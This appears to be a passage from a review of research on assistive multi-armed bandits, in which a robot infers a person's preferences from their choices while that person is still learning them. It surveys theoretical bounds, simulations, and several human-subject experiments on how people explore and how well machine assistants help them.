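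The random bit works badly when rewards can lie in a wide range but usually vary little. If they can range from $-\lambda$ to $\lambda$ but have a standard deviation of 1, the regret bound grows in proportion to $\lambda$. Hanna and colleagues showed that a device needs at least 2.2 bits per reward to preserve the properties they use to keep regret within a factor of 1.5 of the unrestricted case. A suggestion among four arms can carry at most 2 bits. But Lau and Scarlett (2025), in *Quantile Multi-Armed Bandits with 1-bit Feedback*, point out that these properties are sufficient for low regret, not necessary, so another scheme might need fewer bits. A person could also spread a report over several rounds, which the devices can't do because they have no memory.

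Lau and Scarlett found that one bit of information about each reward is more useful when the goal is to find, for example, the arm with the highest median reward instead of the highest average. Their learner queries whether each reward is below a threshold, which it adjusts as it learns. The robot in the assistive bandit can't make such queries, so it has to rely on whatever the human counts as a win.

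The robot also has to know how the human responds to a good outcome. Some diners like variety and order something different after a good meal. A robot that assumed every switch followed a bad meal would steer them toward the dishes they like least.

Real people follow win-stay-lose-shift only approximately. In *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task*, Ramaswamy, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) had 111 people play one bandit with three arms and another with four. On average, players repeated a choice after a reward 82% of the time with three arms and 81% with four. They switched after a punishment 69% of the time with three arms and 72% with four. Individuals varied widely.

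Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann (2017), in *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy*, studied how much this kind of noise costs. In their model, a player sees success or failure signals that are sometimes wrong, with known error rates. If $p_{11}$ is the chance that a success shows up as a success and $p_{00}$ is the same for failures, regret can still grow logarithmically, but their bound contains the factor

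$$\frac{1}{(p_{00}+p_{11}-1)^2}.$$

With $p_{11}=0.82$ and $p_{00}=0.69$, the factor is about 3.8. This is only a rough guide to how hard it is to help a real person. The players in the experiment could receive a reward and a punishment in the same round, the odds drifted over time, and people's choices presumably depended on more than the last outcome.

If the error rates are the same for every arm and the two probabilities add up to more than 1, the best arm still produces the most success signals, so the robot can find it without knowing the exact rates. The robot may fail if the human is more likely to stick with some arms than others, for example by reordering a familiar drink even after a bad cup.

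### When every suggestion counts

In the basic model, a bad suggestion does no harm because the robot can pull another arm. In the turn-taking and robot-first variants, every choice the human makes uses up a pull, and Chan and colleagues found win-stay-lose-shift less attractive, although learners whose strategies were less random and revealed more were still easier to help.

The two arms that give a reward with probabilities 0.8 and 0.4 show why. Suppose that the players take turns and the robot already knows which arm is better. It pulls that arm on every turn, but a fifth of those pulls give no reward, and the human then switches to the worse arm. This loses an average of 0.08 per human turn, or 0.04 per round, and no robot can avoid it in the long run. The ε-greedy learner from before loses only 0.01 per round in the same situation, so here the better learner is also easier to help.

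A robot that moves first can limit the lost reward by making every pull itself once it has enough information. Until then, it must give the human a round each time it checks whether its own last pull produced a reward.

### Is the result surprising?

The same effect appears when people know what they want but act on it imperfectly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight kinds of flawed decision-making in small random environments, including short-sightedness and excessive optimism. An observer who knew the flaw inferred each person's rewards from their behaviour. For seven of the eight kinds, the observer did better with a person who had some degree of the flaw than with a perfectly rational one.

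In one driving simulation, a car had to merge into traffic, and the observer had to work out which of four reward functions the driver had, which takes 2 bits of information. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so their driving revealed less than 0.01 bits. A driver who planned only three steps ahead revealed about 1 bit, because they went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed.

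Chan, Critch and Dragan also proved that random choices can reveal more than perfect ones. This is compatible with the finding that less random learners are easier to help, because the two results concern different kinds of randomness. If someone who prefers mango to durian always chooses mango, an observer never learns how close the two are. If they choose durian more often the closer it comes to mango, an observer who sees enough choices can infer the difference. An ε-greedy learner's random suggestions are unrelated to the values of the arms, so they only obscure the learner's other suggestions.

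The 2019 paper called it surprising that better learners don't always make better teams, but by 2026 Chan thought this was fairly obvious. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* notes that the human in the original assistance game already acts "informatively rather than optimally". The person who made one paperclip and one staple acted this way.

But that person had to know their own preferences and anticipate how the robot would interpret the choice. The win-stay-lose-shift player does neither and isn't trying to communicate. Proposition 5 shows that the robot can still infer everything it needs from the player's suggestions, as long as it has an accurate model of how the player reacts to a win or a loss.

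## How much must the robot know about the way a person learns, and has this been tried with people?

The robots that helped in the simulations had trained on exact copies of the humans they later assisted. A real assistant would have to guess how its user learns, and could be wrong. To measure the effect of a wrong guess, Chan and colleagues paired each trained robot with every simulated human. The numbers below are changes in reward over 50 rounds, compared with leaving the human alone.

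| Simulated human | Robot for ε-greedy | Robot for win-stay-lose-shift | Robot for Thompson sampling | Robot for UCL | Robot for Gittins index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | +2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +0.94 | +3.75 | +0.80 | +0.10 | −2.21 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.33 | +0.66 | +0.60 | +0.44 | −1.53 |
| UCL | +1.76 | −1.19 | +2.51 | +2.43 | +0.74 |
| Gittins index | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 |
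| Informed baseline | +0.24 | +1.17 | +1.24 | +1.28 | −3.09 |

The ε-greedy learner gains 2.13 from the robot built for it and does worse with any of the others. That same robot is the safest choice when we don't know how a person learns, because it helps all four learners who play suboptimally and even helps the informed human a little. The robot built for the Gittins learner is the most dangerous of the five. Chan and colleagues write that it hurts performance across the board, although their table shows a gain of 0.74 for UCL.

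If a designer thinks a user is equally likely to follow any of the five learning strategies, the ε-greedy robot gains 0.81 on average, while the robot that assumes an informed human loses 1.27. Finding out each user's strategy and supplying the matching robot would raise the average gain to 1.64, so a well-chosen guess gets about half of the available benefit. Guessing wrong can be worse than providing no robot. Of the 20 pairings of a learner with a robot built for a different learner, only 9 do better than the learner alone.

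The small differences in the table don't mean much. UCL gained slightly more from the robot trained for Thompson sampling than from the one trained for UCL, so the training did not find the best robot for every learner.

### What an observer can infer from a learner's choices

Perhaps the robot could work out what it needs from the choices themselves. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, studied how well this can work in the inverse bandit problem, where an observer watches a learner without intervening. They proved a limit that holds for every learning strategy, even if the observer knows the strategy and the best arm's average reward. Take a bandit with rewards of 0 or 1 and success probabilities between 1/4 and 3/4, and let $n_i$ be the number of times the learner pulls an inferior arm $i$. There is always a second bandit such that, in at least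 one of the two, the observer's expected error about arm $i$ is at least

$$\frac{1}{16}\min\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[n_i]}},\,1\right).$$

An observer who sees no rewards cannot estimate the mean reward of arm $i$ better than someone who sees all $n_i$ rewards from that arm and averages them. Halving the bound on the error takes four times as many pulls. A good learner pulls inferior arms only about $\log T$ times in $T$ rounds, so four times as many pulls would take $T^4$ rounds, for example a trillion instead of a thousand.

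The observer can approach this limit if the learner's strategy responds to the rewards in a known way. For example, successive elimination tries all remaining arms in turn and drops an arm once its average falls far enough below the leader's. The required distance shrinks as evidence accumulates, so the observer can estimate the gap from when the arm is dropped. In a game of 10,000 rounds, with the rule that Guo and colleagues use, an arm dropped after 200 tries is about 0.6 worse than the leader, and one dropped after 800 tries is about 0.3 worse. If the observer knows only that the learner is a good one, and not what rule it follows, an estimate based on counting pulls has an error that never goes away.

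Some learners reveal nothing about reward sizes. Suppose a person tries arms at random for the first 100 of 1,000 rounds, then settles on the one with the highest average reward. Because the first 100 choices are random and their number is fixed in advance, they would look the same whatever the rewards were.

Guo and colleagues point out that ranking the arms is much easier than estimating their rewards. An assistant doesn't even need a full ranking, only the best arm. When the person in this example settles on an arm, the robot learns which one that person considers best and can keep pulling it without knowing how bad the others were. But the robot gets no useful information in the first 100 rounds, so it can't shorten the trial period or reduce the reward lost during it.

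Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to recover what the learner currently believes, which may differ from the truth. They consider learners who choose at random, with probabilities that depend on their beliefs, as in Thompson sampling. In their reference model, the learner chooses arm $a$ with probability

$$q_a = v\left(\frac{\mu_a-\kappa}{\sigma_a}\right),$$

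where $\mu_a$ is the learner's estimate of the arm's average reward, $\sigma_a$ is their uncertainty about it, $v$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, and $\kappa$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The observer can calculate $\sigma_a$ from the number of pulls, given the learner's initial uncertainty and the noise in the rewards. Reversing $v$ for two arms and subtracting gives the believed gap between them:

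$$\mu_b-\mu_a = \sigma_b\,v^{-1}(q_b)-\sigma_a\,v^{-1}(q_a).$$

Suppose there are two arms, mango and durian, both uncertainties are 0.5, and $v$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A learner who picks mango 80% of the time believes it is 0.84 better than durian. If the observer puts the figure at 80.9%, the estimate rises only to 0.87. For a learner who picks mango 99% of the time, the believed gap is 2.33. The same 0.9-point error would raise that estimate to 3.09, so the method works only while the learner is still exploring.

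The observer no longer needs to know the learner's exact algorithm, because the error stays small if the learner's choice probabilities and beliefs are close to those of the reference model. But the observer does need good estimates of the choice probabilities, and a single choice gives little information about them. In one set of simulations, Petriconi and colleagues made good estimates possible by having the learner update only after every 500, 1,000 or 2,000 choices. In another, they gave the observer the exact probabilities. People don't eat a food 500 times before changing their opinion of it. If the method could work without either condition, it would suit the assistive robot well, since the robot could use the believed gaps and the number of tastings to tell whether a dislike of durian is based on one bite or twenty.

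### People who never find out what they like

Real people may also stop exploring too early. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2018) presents an economic theory of when this happens. Its consumer is rational, plans ahead and learns exactly how much they like a good by consuming enough of it once. The consumer still never tries some goods, because trying them would leave less money for familiar ones. This is more likely if the good is expensive, rare or unpromising at first sight, and if the consumer is poor, impatient, averse to risk or short-lived.

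The theory also predicts that people will stay too pessimistic about some things. They correct their mistakes about things they overrate by trying them, but they avoid the things they underrate and so never learn that they were wrong. Their choices eventually become stable, so an observer could easily assume, wrongly, that they know what they like.

The three economists tested this online with 646 people, who shopped for ten made-up fruits. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points, and players started with a guess that could be off by up to 25 points in some games and 49 in others. Buying one unit revealed the true value. Bread was always available and known to be worth 65 points, but each fruit appeared in only a quarter or half of the rounds.

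Only 16% of those who played 10 rounds tried everything, compared with 50% of those who played 20. By the end, about a third of players in both groups had tried every fruit that looked better than bread but missed at least one that was better. The average error in players' beliefs started near zero and fell to −2.9 points after 10 rounds and −2.0 after 20, as the theory predicted.

In the final round, players earned 90.7% of the possible points in the short game and 95.4% in the long one. Delaney and colleagues take this as evidence that undiscovered tastes cause a lasting loss. Some of the loss must have another cause, because in 21% of all choices players bought something they knew to be worse than another available good. The tastes were also artificial. The experimenters assigned them so that they could measure what players missed, and made learning them much easier than learning whether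 one likes durian.

A robot would not necessarily help the consumer in the theory, who leaves some fruit untried because they don't expect trying it to be worthwhile. A robot that knows no more than the consumer can't improve on this decision, just as it can't improve on the Gittins learner. The players planned less carefully. Those with 20 rounds to play did not try more fruits in the first round than those with 10, although they had longer to benefit from what they learned. A robot could help with this kind of mistake.

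### People paired with artificial players

Delaney and colleagues' players had no assistant, but in *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, 52 people recruited online played slot machines both alone and with four different agents. Each game had 30 pulls across six machines, each paying between 0 and 4 points. With an agent, the player named a machine, saw the agent's suggestion, and then made the final choice.

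Two of the agents were greedy players, one choosing at random 10% of the time and the other 90%. A third used the upper confidence bound rule (UCB), which adds a bonus to the averages of machines it has rarely tried. The fourth, a "horizon-aware" version of UCB, gradually reduced this bonus to zero by the last pull.

People playing alone had an average regret of 23, the same as UCB and one point more than the horizon-aware agent. The greedy agents did much worse, at 36 and 40. Only the horizon-aware agent improved people's results, and together they did better than either did alone. Teams with this agent beat teams with ordinary UCB by 6 points on average, although the two agents were only one point apart by themselves. By itself, the greedy agent with 10% random choices was 13 points worse than UCB, but people did about equally well with either.

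When people saw a suggestion, they switched to the agent's machine only about 4% of the time, or roughly once per game. The suggestions mainly affected later choices. People playing alone took an average of 5.4 pulls to choose a machine that the horizon-aware agent would have suggested, compared with fewer than two when its suggestions were on screen.

In the assistive bandit, the human's next suggestion depends only on past pulls and rewards. If people also treat the robot's behaviour as advice, a model of how they learn alone will mispredict how they learn with a robot. For example, a person who asks for mango and gets durian may well wonder what the robot knows, and that could change what they suggest next.

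The researchers also sorted the players by hand according to how they explored: 21 sampled widely and then settled down, and 31 explored at about the same rate throughout. In the first group, 57% got their best score with the horizon-aware agent and 7% with the 10% greedy one. In the second group, 16% did best with the horizon-aware agent and 39% with the greedy one. This is weak evidence that people do better with an agent that explores as they do. The second group's average regret was about the same with both agents, because the players who did best with the horizon-aware agent gained more from it.

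The experiment tests whether a machine can influence a learner, but its agents did not try to infer anything from the person's choices. They based their suggestions on the rewards, which the assistive robot never sees.

### A robot that modelled how people learn

In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) estimated the learning process from human data. They trained a neural network to predict how a person's beliefs change with experience, rather than choosing a strategy such as ε-greedy in advance. They couldn't observe the beliefs, so they assumed that people act nearly optimally given what they currently believe, and looked for the sequence of beliefs that best explained the actions.

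Twelve people supplied the data by steering a robot arm with hand gestures. The software made the arm drift in one direction, which they had to learn to correct for. The researchers then used this model to build a teaching robot and tested it on ten other people. The arm's movement was an equal mix of the person's command and the robot's. At first, the robot exaggerated the drift so that the person would notice it sooner.

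With the teaching robot, people's commands were closer to the best possible ones than when they learned unaided ($F(1,19) = 12.9$, $p = 0.001$), but they reported no significant difference in how easy the arm was to control or how well they understood it. Tian and colleagues suggest that the sessions, with runs of about a minute each, were too short for people to notice the improvement.

The study shows that a useful model of human learning can be built with data from a dozen people. It doesn't show that the model was necessary, because the only alternative tested on real users was no teaching. A robot with no model of the user might have done as well by exaggerating the drift for the first few seconds.

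More importantly, the participants were learning how a robot arm moves, not what they like. The robot had the correct answer from the start and only had to teach it. With durian, nobody knows whether the person likes it until they have tasted it, and even then the robot has to infer the answer. The study also assumed that people always act on their current beliefs, which is less realistic when they are learning their own tastes. Such people would never try something just to find out whether they like it, and this kind of experimenting makes a learner's choices hard to interpret.

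Tian and colleagues studied changing preferences in simulation. In one test, a simulated person wanted to put an object in a tray, not noticing that the tray was too full, and the robot steered them toward an emptier one. In another, the person preferred to reach for a cup in a straight line, while the robot knew that approaching from above worked better. A robot that expected the person to learn pushed harder at first and needed to help less later. But in these tests too, in the paper's words, "the robot knows best".

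### What became of the model

In a 2026 review, Chan criticized the paper for its narrow setting, lack of a practical method, and lack of human data. Chan thought a simple application to real people should have replaced most of the theorems and some of the simulations, and that it would also have helped show how to use the idea in practice.

Chan also thought that almost no one in AI safety had built on the work, mainly because assistance games never caught on. They proved too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings. By 2022 the usual approach was to train a reward model on people's stated preferences and then train a neural network to score well on it. That approach doesn't involve a human acting alongside the AI system or account for people who are unsure what they want.

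*Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) extended the model to a simulated human who is too afraid of risk. The robot knows the exact form of this bias and sees which kind of reward each pull produced, though not what it is worth to the human. Even with an exact description of the bias, the robot achieved little. When the riskier of two arms was better, the human and robot together earned 84.1 on average over 300 rounds, against 82.0 for the human alone, a difference just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.058$). When the safer arm was better, the human's caution was an advantage, and the robot's correction reduced earnings from 161.4 to 159.2.

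Guo and colleagues and Tian and colleagues also cite the 2019 paper, and both make progress on problems it left open. This progress is compatible with Chan's verdict on AI safety, because these are contributions to statistics and robotics. The robot-arm study partly answers Chan's complaint about the missing human data, since it fitted a learning model to real people. But none of these studies ran an experiment like the durian example, in which people try things they may or may not like while an assistant sees only what they ask for.
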